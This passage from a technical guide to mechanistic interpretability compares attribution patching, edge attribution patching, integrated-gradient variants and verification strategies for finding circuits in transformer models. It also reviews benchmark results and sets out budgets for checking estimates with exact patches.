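Their advice depends on the size of the unit. They recommend gradients for heads and neurons, which are numerous and respond more linearly. They suggest both corrections for a single prompt pair, but for many pairs, only the softmax correction for the parts of heads and no correction for neurons. They are less confident about whole layers and groups of layers, for which they suggest ordinary patching, or group tests if the prompt is long.

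### From units to edges

Gradients save even more when the units are edges. Let $o_u$ be the vector that an earlier unit $u$ adds to the residual stream, and $r_v$ the input that a later unit $v$ reads from it. The estimated effect of the edge between them is

$$\hat{e}(u \to v) = (o'_u - o_u)\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial r_v}$$

The difference in activations depends only on the earlier unit, and the gradient depends only on the later one. GPT-2 small has 157 units that write to the stream and 445 inputs that read from it (three for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the final output). The experimenter calculates 157 differences and 445 gradients at each position, and then needs only a dot product for each of the 32,491 edges.

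Kramár and colleagues calculate that in Pythia-2.8B, the dot products take more compute than finding the differences and gradients, even when each MLP layer is a single unit. If each neuron were a unit, GPT-2 small would have 623 million neuron-to-neuron edges, 11 times the number of weights in its MLP layers. Storing that many estimates is also a problem, so it may be better to keep only the largest. Kramár and colleagues would leave out GradDrop for edges, because paths that cancel each other show up as separate edges.

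Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced this method as edge attribution patching in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They compared it with ACDC on three tasks for which other researchers had found circuits by hand. Edge attribution patching was better at ranking the circuit's edges above the rest on two tasks, and a version of ACDC was better on the third.

Its individual estimates were much less accurate than this suggests. Syed and colleagues compared them with exact patching in a four-layer model that completes Python docstrings and found an $R^2$ of 0.27, so the gradient scores accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the true effects. This is one small model and one task, but the result is a strong reason not to treat the estimates as measurements. The method can still find a good circuit, because the important edges only have to rank near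 the top.

The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues take to mean that the gradient makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but the slope alone doesn't show this. The slope of an ordinary least-squares line equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation is √0.27 = 0.52, so the two sets of scores must be about equally spread out, and random scatter is enough to explain a slope near one half. The evidence of overestimation is better for the largest outliers. When Syed and colleagues moved those activations gradually from clean to corrupted, the score changed quickly at first and then leveled off.

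Gradient estimates fail completely with some scores. One is the KL divergence, which the ACDC paper recommends. It measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. It is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so the clean run is at a minimum. All the gradients there are zero, so the estimated effect of every edge is zero too. Using a logit difference as the score avoids this problem.

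### Gradients at several points

Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the slope over several points between the two prompts. When a single activation moves from its clean to its corrupted value in small steps, the average slope times the distance approaches the exact effect. In the saturated example, five evenly spaced points between 6 and −1 give an average slope of 0.105 and a predicted change of −0.737, compared with the true −0.729.

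Doing this separately for each unit would, like exact patching, require separate runs for every unit. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other. Each step gives gradients for all units at once, so $m$ steps take about as much compute as $3m$ forward passes. But all the other activations also change, so the average gradient is no longer exact for any particular unit. Another version moves activations inside the network instead of the embeddings. Both versions work with the KL divergence because they compute most of the gradients at points away from its minimum. Other corrections add second-order terms or learn from a sample of exact patches.

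Relevance patching keeps the single backward pass but replaces the gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules that divides the output score among each layer's activations so that the total stays the same from one layer to the next. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared it with EAP-IG on six tasks and five models. The two methods' scores for heads and MLP layers had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

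Li and Subramani then built circuits from the units that were in the top 10% on at least half of a task's examples. Of all the heads and MLP layers that either method selected for a task, both selected only 23% on average. For neurons, the figure was 16%. By the same measure, EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. In the two Gemma-2 models, over 93% of the units in EAP-IG's circuits were MLP layers. This comparison didn't include exact patching, so it doesn't show which method is more accurate.

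Another alternative, from Hsu and colleagues, uses no gradients. It splits each activation into the part that comes from a chosen unit and the rest, then calculates how each operation in the model passes on both parts. It runs in seconds and scores heads at single positions. On three tasks, it separated the heads in circuits found by hand from other heads with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Edge attribution patching was about as fast and slightly less accurate on two of the tasks.

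### Results on the MIB benchmark

*MIB* compares these methods by how well the resulting circuits work, which avoids relying on circuits found by hand. Let $f(k)$ be the share of the normal logit difference that remains when only the highest-ranked fraction $k$ of a model's edges is left intact. On this scale, 0 is the model with every edge corrupted and 1 is the full model. The benchmark summarizes the results for many circuit sizes in two numbers:

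$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a method finds edges that help the right answer. It can exceed 1, because a circuit without the edges that work against the right answer can outperform the full model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how closely a circuit matches the model's behavior, including the parts that lower the model's score. The earlier scores for exact patching are CMD scores, where 0 is best.

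Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a competition on this benchmark in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. These are some of the CPR scores, where higher is better:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of edges | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | not run |
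| Edge attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG, moving the inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| EAP-IG, moving the activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Attribution patching of whole units | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.69 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 1.87 |
| Average of four methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | not run |

Integrated gradients computed by moving the inputs improved on plain edge attribution patching in all 11 combinations of model and task. The two methods were closer by CMD, where lower is better, with integrated gradients better in four combinations, worse in three and equal in four. The largest difference was on IOI in Qwen, where integrated gradients lowered the score from 0.15 to 0.02. On the harder science questions in Llama, plain edge attribution patching was slightly better, at 0.18 against 0.22. Integrated gradients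 are therefore a good default for finding edges that support a behavior, but the extra passes are less clearly worthwhile for reproducing everything the model does.

The best unit also depended on the task. Edges did far better than whole units on IOI, but whole units did better on multiple-choice questions in Llama. They did so even though the scoring rule counts a whole unit as all of its outgoing edges, so a small circuit can include very few units.

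The choice of replacement activation can matter more than the method of calculating the gradient. When edge attribution patching used average activations instead of activations from the corrupted prompt, its CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small rose from 0.03 to 0.29. This is partly because the benchmark tests circuits by patching in corrupted activations, so scores based on averages estimate the effects of a different intervention.

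The submission in the last row of the table averaged the edge scores from plain edge attribution patching, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask. Starting the mask from EAP-IG's scores helped its training converge faster. The average had the best CPR in all three combinations the team entered, but they did not run it on the two larger models.

Another team noticed that an edge's score can be positive on some examples and negative on others, so they resampled the training examples and kept only edges whose scores kept the same sign. Arad and colleagues suggest that this may make circuits behave more like the full model. The method scored a CMD of 0.01 on IOI in Qwen, but 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama, where EAP-IG scored about 0.14. Having only 110 training examples for that task may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the method scored 0.07 in Gemma with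 the same number.

*MIB* includes a model trained to solve IOI with a specified circuit, so a method can be tested on whether it ranks the true edges above the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect, edge attribution patching scored 0.73, and EAP-IG scored 0.71 when it interpolated the inputs and 0.81 when it interpolated the activations. These scores are low enough that the top edges still need exact patching. The shared task's tables don't include relevance patching.

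### A case where edge attribution failed

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to check the resulting circuit on every new task. The team studied why seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters fail to close the right number of parentheses in a line of code. They first tried edge attribution patching, but report that the circuits did not reproduce the models' behavior reasonably well. They then switched to exact patching for the attention heads and kept every MLP layer in the circuit, because searching those layers too would have taken too much compute.

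Rai and colleagues mention the failure in a single sentence, without scores, so the cause is unclear. Their measure of a head's effect may have contributed, if they also used it with the gradient method. The measure divides changes in probability by the probabilities, which makes it much more curved than a logit difference. The models also use many MLP neurons for this task, and Nanda expects gradients to be less reliable in circuits that depend heavily on MLP layers.

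Patching heads instead of edges made exact patching practical again. Llama-2 7B has 1,024 heads, so a full sweep takes 1,024 passes per prompt pair, compared with about 1.6 million for its edges. Rai and colleagues learned which heads mattered, but not how they were connected or which MLP layers were involved.

### Choosing a method for each kind of unit

An experimenter should measure every unit's effect exactly, by patching it, if there is enough compute to run one pass per unit for each prompt pair. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and 100 pairs, that means 14,400 short passes. When there are too many units for this, the best method depends on how large a change each patch makes and whether the unit feeds directly into a softmax. In the table, the counts for GPT-2 small are for a 15-token prompt and those for Chinchilla are for 1,024 tokens. Where the table lists gradients as the best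 method, the experimenter should patch the highest-ranked units afterward to measure their effects exactly.

| Unit | GPT-2 small | Chinchilla | Recommended method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP outputs | 24 | 160 | Exact patching of every unit |
| Attention and MLP outputs at each position | 360 | 163,840 | Exact patching; for long prompts, Blocks on one pair or Subsampling on many |
| Residual stream at each layer and position | 180 | 81,920 | Exact patching, with fewer layers and positions if necessary; gradients only as a rough guide |
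| Heads | 144 | 5,120 | Exact patching if affordable; otherwise attribution patching |
| Heads at each position | 2,160 | 5,242,880 | Attribution patching |
| Queries and keys at each position | 4,320 | 10,485,760 | Attribution patching with the exact softmax; add GradDrop for a single pair |
| Neurons at each position | 552,960 | 2,684,354,560 | Attribution patching on the neurons' outputs; add GradDrop for a single pair |
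| Edges between heads and MLPs | 32,491 | 39,667,961 | Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, then a test of the whole circuit |

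## Checking the estimates with a limited number of exact patches

An exact patch takes one forward pass per prompt pair and can identify a false positive, which is a unit with a high estimate but little true effect. A false negative has a low estimate, like the thousands of units that don't matter, so the only certain way to find it is to patch all the low-ranked units, which the estimates were meant to avoid.

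Kramár and colleagues therefore use attribution patching as a filter. They sort the units by the absolute size of their estimates, then patch them one at a time from the top, a step they call verification. If an experimenter does this for the neurons of GPT-2 small and 30 of the top 100 have no effect, those 30 passes are wasted. An important neuron ranked 20,000th isn't patched until pass 20,000.

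### The cost of verified recall

Kramár and colleagues compare search methods by the cost of verified recall, the number of forward passes needed to find and patch the $K$ units with the largest true effects. For a method that ranks all the units first, it is

$$\text{cost}(K) = C_{\text{est}} + \max_{u \,\in\, \text{true top } K} \text{rank}(u)$$

Here $C_{\text{est}}$ is the cost of the estimates and $\text{rank}(u)$ is the unit's place in the estimated order. A single badly ranked unit can therefore determine the cost. Suppose the estimates take four passes and the three strongest units have estimated ranks 1, 2 and 40:

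| Units to find | Passes needed | Passes with a perfect ranking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| The top two | 6 | 2 | 3.0 |
| The top three | 44 | 3 | 14.7 |

To summarize a method in one number, they take a geometric mean of these ratios with weights of $1/K$, so ranks 1 to 10 count roughly as much as ranks 11 to 100. The example scores 5.3, where 1 is perfect.

Patching $N$ units in random order takes $K(N+1)/(K+1)$ passes on average to find the top $K$. For the 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small, that is about 18,400 passes for the strongest neuron and 33,500 for the top ten.

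On Pythia-12B, attribution patching beat both brute force and the group-testing methods by this measure, and AtP\*, which corrects for saturated attention and canceling effects, did better still. The comparison gave the group-testing methods an advantage, because Kramár and colleagues tried several block sizes and sampling rates and reported the best results. An experimenter wouldn't know the best settings in advance, and attribution patching has no such settings.

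AtP\* isn't the most efficient method at every rank. In this 36-layer model, its correction for canceling effects takes about as much compute as 72 forward passes. That is a large share of the compute needed to find the first few units, and the correction helps only if it recovers a false negative. When Kramár and colleagues required 90% of the top units instead of all of them, their results showed that only a small minority of units were false negatives under AtP\*. Most of the important units can be found with little compute, but finding the rest can take a lot.

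Calculating this cost requires knowing every unit's true effect. It is useful for comparing methods on a model where someone has already patched every unit, but it can't show whether a new search is complete.

### Bounding the largest missed effect

For a new search, Kramár and colleagues propose a test that puts an upper limit on the effect of any unit the search missed:

1. Set aside the units with the highest estimates. They used the top 1,024.
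2. Patch many random subsets of the remaining units. With several prompt pairs, draw a pair at random for each subset.
3. Estimate each unit's effect from these subsets, as in Subsampling.
4. Calculate the largest true effect that is compatible with this estimate at the chosen confidence level.
5. Take the highest of these limits over all the remaining units.

The fourth step uses Welch's t-test, which compares two averages whose spreads may differ. For one unit, the limit is

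$$\theta = \left|\bar{I}_+ - \bar{I}_-\right| + t \sqrt{\frac{s_+^2}{m_+} + \frac{s_-^2}{m_-}}$$

Here $\bar{I}_+$ and $s_+$ are the mean and standard deviation of the effect over the $m_+$ subsets that contained the unit. The symbols with a minus sign are the same quantities for the other subsets, and $t$ is about 2.4 for 99% confidence with around 100 subsets containing the unit.

Suppose 10,000 subsets each contain 1% of the neurons, so each neuron is in about 100 subsets. If the subsets' effects have a standard deviation of 0.2, the square root is 0.020. A neuron whose two averages differ by 0.02 then has a limit of 0.02 + 2.4 × 0.020, or about 0.07.

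The overall limit is higher because it comes from the neuron with the least favorable result. Even if no neuron had any effect, the largest difference among 36,864 neurons would be about four standard errors by chance, and the overall limit would be about 0.13. Halving this limit would take four times as many passes.

In one experiment, the limit settled fairly early at the size of the largest actual false negative. In another, on prompts with no large false negative, it kept falling as the number of subsets grew. The subset test takes relatively little compute when there are many prompts. Verifying 1,024 units on 100 prompt pairs takes 102,400 passes, while the same 10,000 subsets can cover all the pairs.

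The limit has the same weaknesses as Subsampling. Interactions between units can bias it in either direction, and it could be near zero for a unit whose effects cancel across prompts.

### Which estimates to distrust

Verification starts with the largest estimates, but these aren't necessarily the least accurate ones. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate which estimates are likely to be wrong. The largest part of the error usually comes from the first term of the Taylor expansion that attribution patching leaves out:

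$$\text{exact effect} - \text{estimate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

The vector $\delta$ is the change that the patch makes to the activation. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the unit's entries, and it describes how the slope changes as the activation moves along $\delta$.

The Hessian has to account for all later computation in the network. Zhang and Wang found that this full curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%.

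They divide the Hessian term by the estimate to get a reliability score:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\text{estimate}|}$$

A score near 0 suggests the estimate is accurate, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Adding the Hessian term to the estimate gives a corrected value.

On 50 IOI prompts, head 4.11 in GPT-2 small ranked 7th of 144 heads by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which estimated its effect as 0.174 when the true effect was 0.765. An experimenter who verified only the top 26 heads by estimated effect, the number in the known circuit, would have missed it by one place. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the 0.3 at which Zhang and Wang flag a unit. The correction raised its estimate to 0.404 and its rank to 12th.

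The correction works less well when a patch makes a very large change. In the earlier example of saturated attention, the weight fell by 0.73, but attribution patching predicted a fall of 0.017. Adding the Hessian term raises the prediction to 0.077, which is still less than a ninth of the actual fall, because the curvature at the starting point is almost as misleading as the slope.

Zhang and Wang therefore also split the patch into $K$ equal steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at each one. When the score is smooth enough, the upper bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. With five steps, the estimated fall in the attention example is 0.755, within 4% of the true value.

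The next table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Task and model | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| IOI, Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| IOI, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
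| IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Later year, Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| Later year, Llama-3.1 8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Factual completion, Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Factual completion, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 |
| Factual completion, Gemma-2 2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Factual completion, Llama-3.1 8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
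| Factual completion, Gemma-2 9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

One step made the estimates much worse on IOI in Pythia-410M, where the patches were too large for a single step. Five steps improved the estimates in every case, but only by 4 to 11 points on factual completion. Even integrated gradients, calculated separately for each head with ten steps, left an error of 41% on that task in Gemma-2 2B. Much of the error there may come from something other than smooth curvature.

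The benefit also depends on the kind of unit. The correction reduced the median error from about 34% to between 12% and 16% for neurons patched before their nonlinear function, and from over 40% to about 14% for the residual stream. It hardly changed the median errors for neurons patched after the nonlinear function, which were already only 4% to 6%.

The correction doesn't change the overall order of heads much either. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation with exact patching was 0.57 with or without it. The benefit came from moving a few misplaced heads, such as 4.11, across the cutoff.

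### Whether the correction is cheaper than patching

Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the units with high reliability scores. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the compute. A threshold of 0.3 flagged between 7% and 19% of the units in three other models and reduced the median error by 10% to 30%.

The saving in computation is less clear than the first result suggests, because the reliability score already contains the Hessian term. Once an experimenter has calculated the score, the one-step correction only requires an addition. The 28% seems to leave out the computation needed for scoring, so selecting units by this score makes most sense for corrections with several steps.

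The score also produces many false positives. Among heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all units, and only 36% of the flagged units had errors that large.

An experimenter can calculate the Hessian term with one extra backward pass, which gives the product $H\delta$ without building the whole matrix. When Zhang and Wang processed all components together, the correction took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching.

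However, a joint product doesn't isolate one head's curvature. The result for head $i$ is

$$\sum_j \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\, \delta_j$$

which includes its interactions with every other head $j$. These can be large. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that with all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, the combined size of a head's interactions was typically 77 times its own curvature.

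Isolating each head's curvature takes a separate product, and on their hardware one product took as long as about 15 exact patches. Part of the difference arose because they ran the patches 16 at a time and the products one by one. Even without batching, a product takes more compute, because it needs a forward pass and two backward passes while an exact patch needs only one forward pass. For a short list of suspected units, exact patching takes less compute and is more accurate.

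### Correcting estimates that nobody has checked

An exact patch gives a unit's true effect and also shows how far off its estimate was. If other estimates are wrong in a similar way, the same measurement can help correct them. Zhang and colleagues use this idea in a method called GUIDED-AP. On a single prompt, it spends 256 exact patches on a layer as follows:

1. Estimate the effects of all neurons in the layer by attribution patching.
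2. Sort the neurons by the absolute size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
3. Patch eight random neurons from each group and record how far each exact effect is from its estimate.
4. Take the median of these 64 errors and add it to the estimate of every neuron that has not been patched.
5. Spend the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

In Gemma-2 9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, GUIDED-AP gave a lower average error than spending the same running time verifying the largest estimates and leaving the rest uncorrected. The reduction was 17% on IOI, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject-verb agreement. When the exact effects used to measure the error were calculated with a more precise output layer, the reductions were 10% to 23%.

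The sample of neurons needs to be representative. Shifting the estimates by the median error of the 256 highest-ranked neurons made the results worse in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled the error on IOI in Gemma. The sample doesn't have to be large, since 32 neurons worked about as well as 64.

This method makes the estimates of many small effects more accurate, but it doesn't fix false negatives. Adding the same number to every unpatched estimate doesn't change their signed order, so it can't identify a neuron whose effect the gradient badly underestimated. The original estimates were also fairly accurate in total, with a summed error under 2% of the summed true effects in a comparison on 30 groups of prompts. Both methods found nearly all of the ten strongest neurons.

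The comparison also depends on the accuracy required. To bring the error on IOI below 1%, verification alone needed 2,416 patches per layer and took 7.9 times as long as GUIDED-AP. On subject-verb agreement, 32 patches were enough, and verification took about a third as long as GUIDED-AP. GUIDED-AP missed the target on factual completion, with an error of 1.2%.

### Reusing errors across prompts

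A second version of GUIDED-AP learns the typical size of each attention head's error from one set of prompts and uses it to choose which heads to verify on later prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 groups of prompts for each task in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The heads' errors had correlations of 0.57 to 0.81 between two halves of these prompts.

Where the learned choice helped, Zhang and colleagues projected that the learning phase would break even only after 1,900 to 24,000 prompts, with 16 heads verified on each. This range also covers a version that learns from curvature instead of exact patches. At 1,000 prompts, none of their 120 comparisons clearly favored learning, and 108 clearly favored using the compute for more verification. Even at 10,000 prompts, choosing heads by their learned errors gave a 29% higher average error on IOI in Qwen2.5 than verifying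 those with the largest estimates.

Correcting a head's average effect over many prompts worked better on some tasks. On factual completion, adding each head's average measured error reduced the error of these averages by 75% to 79%, without any exact patches on the new prompts. Where the correction helped, it broke even after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

On IOI in Qwen2.5, the same correction increased the error of the averages by 52%. Zhang and colleagues had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimates were large, and they suggest that the errors there were not typical. A correction helps only if it moves the estimates in the right direction and is less than twice as large as their true average error. If the estimates are too low by 0.10 on average, adding 0.15 makes them more accurate, but adding 0.25 makes them less accurate.

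### Screening before a more expensive search

Exact patching of single units isn't the only possible second stage. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, first use edge attribution patching to discard the least promising edges, then apply edge pruning, which trains a mask over the ones that remain. They call the combination HAP. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they compared circuits that each left out about 94% of the edges:

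| Method | Running time | Accuracy against the hand-found circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 4 s | 0.698 | 3.13 |
| Edge pruning | 2,921 s | 0.772 | 3.48 |
| HAP | 1,579 s | 0.759 | 3.42 |

HAP took 46% less time than edge pruning and gave nearly the same results. It also kept all four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Edge attribution patching dropped some of these heads when used alone to find the small circuit, because their individual scores were low.

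Gu and colleagues avoided this by setting a very low threshold in the first stage. A low threshold keeps edges with modest scores, but not those whose estimates are close to zero because of saturation or cancellation. They tested only one task in one small model and did not tune the threshold, so the time saved in other models could be quite different.

*APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) screens attention heads before path patching, the backward search that Wang and colleagues used on IOI. One pruning method scores each head by its weights and activations. The other replaces the activations with the difference in activations between the clean and corrupted runs, which favors heads that respond to the detail that changed. APP keeps every head that either method selects.

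This reduced the number of candidate heads by 56% on average and the running time by 60% to 93%. The running time can fall by a larger percentage than the number of heads because path patching tests connections between heads. If 44% of the heads remain, they form only about 19% of the original pairs.

Neither pruning score measures a head's effect on the output. A head whose activation changes only slightly can get a low score even if later layers are very sensitive to that change. In GPT-2 small, each pruning method alone kept about 86% of the heads that path patching had selected. Combining the two lists should keep more of them, but path patching can't recover a head that both methods discard.

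Path patching isn't a perfect reference either. Andersen and colleagues found that, on a task about Python docstrings, a pruned circuit performed better than the path-patching circuit even though it lacked some of that circuit's heads.

### How many prompts a stable ranking needs

Rankings can change with the choice of prompts as well as with the method. The number of prompts needed depends on how close together the units are. If two units' effects differ by $d$ on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of $s$ across prompt pairs, putting them in the right order with reasonable confidence takes about

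$$n \approx \left(\frac{2s}{d}\right)^2$$

With $s = 0.2$, detecting a gap of 0.10 takes 16 pairs and detecting a gap of 0.02 takes 400. The ranking of the strongest units therefore becomes clear after relatively few pairs, while the ranking of those near the cutoff may never become clear with a practical number of pairs.

There is little direct evidence on how many prompts are enough. Zhang and Wang found that their average error reduction settled after 10 to 15 prompts, but individual heads can still change rank while that average is stable. Zhang and colleagues ranked heads by their expected error on two sets of 25 prompt groups and found that 12 to 16 of the top 16 heads were the same. This overlap probably overstates how stable the ranking is, because they fitted the ranking model to both sets together.

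A reasonable starting point is 20 to 40 prompt pairs for exact patching and 100 for gradient estimates, which take much less compute. Comparing the rankings from two halves of the pairs, as in the search by hand, shows whether there are enough pairs. If the rankings disagree mainly near the cutoff, it is better to verify further down the ranking than to add prompts. If they disagree near the top, the search needs more prompts.

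Averages can also hide units that matter only on certain prompts. Kramár and colleagues saw a few units in IOI that responded to one particular name. Such a unit has a low average effect over many names, and adding more prompts doesn't change that. An experimenter who saves the estimate for each prompt pair can look for units with a few very large values.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an experimenter has enough compute for 20,000 forward passes and wants to find the important neurons in GPT-2 small. Patching all 36,864 neurons on 40 prompt pairs would take about 1.5 million passes. One way to divide the budget is:

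| Stage | What it covers | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Attribution patching on 100 pairs | 400 |
| Verification | The top 200 neurons on 40 pairs | 8,000 |
| Random single neurons | 64 lower-ranked neurons on 25 pairs | 1,600 |
| Random subsets | 10,000 subsets of lower-ranked neurons, each on one pair | 10,000 |

These proportions are a judgment, not the result of an experiment, and the experimenter should adjust them as the results come in:

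1. **Choose the smallest effect worth finding before starting.** Without this threshold, there is no clear point at which to stop.
2. **Screen every neuron and check the ranking on two halves of the prompts.** If the halves disagree near the top, add prompts before verifying anything.
3. **Verify from the top in batches of about 50.** Stop when a whole batch contains no effect above the threshold. If the last batch still contains several, move passes from the later stages to this one.
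4. **Patch the random single neurons.** Draw them evenly from across the lower ranks, as GUIDED-AP does. Their errors show how accurate the unverified estimates are and whether a common shift would improve them.
5. **Patch the random subsets and calculate the limit on the largest missed effect.** If a neuron's limit is above the threshold, patch that neuron exactly and remove it from the list. Then recalculate the overall limit for the rest.

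Patching random single neurons can't replace patching the subsets. If none of the 64 single neurons has an effect above the threshold, the experimenter can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the lower-ranked neurons do, but that could still mean about 1,700 missed neurons. Patching the subsets tests each neuron about 100 times, so it is much better at detecting a rare large effect, although it depends on the neurons' effects roughly adding up.

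The best way to divide the budget depends on the purpose of the search. Someone who needs only a few strong neurons for a further experiment can skip the subsets and verify more of the ranking, while someone who wants to claim that no other neuron matters should spend most of the budget on the subsets. Neither the ranking nor the subsets are necessary for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, because 20,000 passes are enough to patch every head on 138 prompt pairs.

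## Effects that a coarse unit hides and effects that disappear when it is split

Suppose a layer contains three active heads. Patching them one at a time changes the score by +3.0, +1.5 and −4.2. If the effects add up, patching the whole layer changes the score by only 0.3, so a search with a threshold of 0.5 doesn't split the layer and misses all three heads.

An effect can also disappear when a unit is split. Patching a whole layer can have a large effect even when patching any single head in it does not, for example because any one of the heads can perform the task alone. An experimenter who tests the heads one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

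### Opposite signs within a layer

GPT-2 small has heads with opposite effects on IOI, mostly in different layers. The name movers are in layers 9 and 10, and the negative heads that work against them are in layers 10 and 11, so only layer 10 contains both. This fits the TransformerLens layer sweep, in which layer 9 helped the right answer but layers 10 and 11 did not. Wang and colleagues report effects for heads, not layers, so it is unclear how much cancels in layer 10. A search that rejected layer 10 because its total effect was small would miss six of the circuit's 26 heads.

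The amount of cancellation can also change during a search. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three name movers, the negative heads lowered the score less than before, and head 10.7 began to raise it. A total effect close to zero in the intact model may therefore be large once other heads are disabled.

Splitting a layer into heads reveals this kind of cancellation, but not cancellation between the direct and indirect paths of a single head, which GradDrop is meant to detect.

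### Opposite signs across positions

Many automatic searches give each edge one score for the whole prompt by adding up its scores at all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues describe two errors that this causes in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. The following invented example has three edges and a 15-token prompt:

| Edge | Scores by position | Signed sum | Largest absolute score |
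|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 at one position, −0.9 at another | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| B | +0.6 at one position | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | +0.05 at every position | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The signed sum ranks edge A last, although its effects at single positions are the largest in the table. It ranks edge C first, although C has a tiny effect at every position. Ranking by the largest absolute score reverses the order.

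Haklay and colleagues measured both errors on IOI in GPT-2 small, using edge attribution patching. To measure cancellation, they ranked the edges in two ways. For one ranking, they added up the absolute scores at every position. For the other, they added up the signed scores, then took the absolute value of each prompt's total. The top 1% of the two rankings, about 325 edges each, differed by 17.1%, or roughly 56 edges. When they ranked edges the same way on different subsets of the data, the top 1% differed by only 3.9%.

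Comparing the sum of an edge's absolute scores with its largest absolute score at any position shows how much weak but widespread edges gain from summing. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.5% between these two rankings, compared with 3.6% between subsets. These percentages measure how much the rankings change, not how much of the effect cancels, and they come from gradient estimates for one task in one small model.

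Their solution, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores edges separately at each position. The usual formula for edges only covers connections within a position, but attention also moves information between positions. For each head and each pair of positions $j \le i$, PEAP therefore adds three edges, one each for the query, key and value. It replaces one of these vectors with its corrupted version, recalculates the head's output at position $i$ and multiplies the change by the gradient:

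$$\hat{e} = (h_i^{*} - h_i)\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i}$$

Here $h_i^{*}$ is the recalculated output. For a query edge, only the match score between positions $i$ and $j$ changes. PEAP recalculates the softmax exactly, so it also avoids the false negatives from saturated attention weights.

The graph becomes much larger when it treats token positions separately. On a 15-token prompt, GPT-2 small has about 485,000 edges within positions, plus 144 × 120 × 3 = 51,840 attention edges. Patching every edge exactly would take more than half a million passes per prompt pair.

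To average over prompts of different lengths, one has to match up their positions. PEAP does this by dividing each prompt into labeled spans, and the choice of spans matters. The later-year task uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". When Haklay and colleagues asked a language model to choose the spans, it put all four digits of the first year in one span. When they also told it which tokens most influenced the answer, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the researchers had done by hand. Small circuits found with these spans matched the full model's answers better.

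Spans are still coarse units. PEAP sums the signed scores within each span and then averages these sums over prompts, so opposite effects can cancel at either step.

On the later-year task, position-aware circuits matched the model about as well as ordinary circuits while using orders of magnitude fewer edges. They were also smaller on IOI and on a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B. Part of this reduction comes from how Haklay and colleagues count edges, because a circuit that ignores position has to include each of its edges at every position.

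### Testing the selected edges or everything their units send

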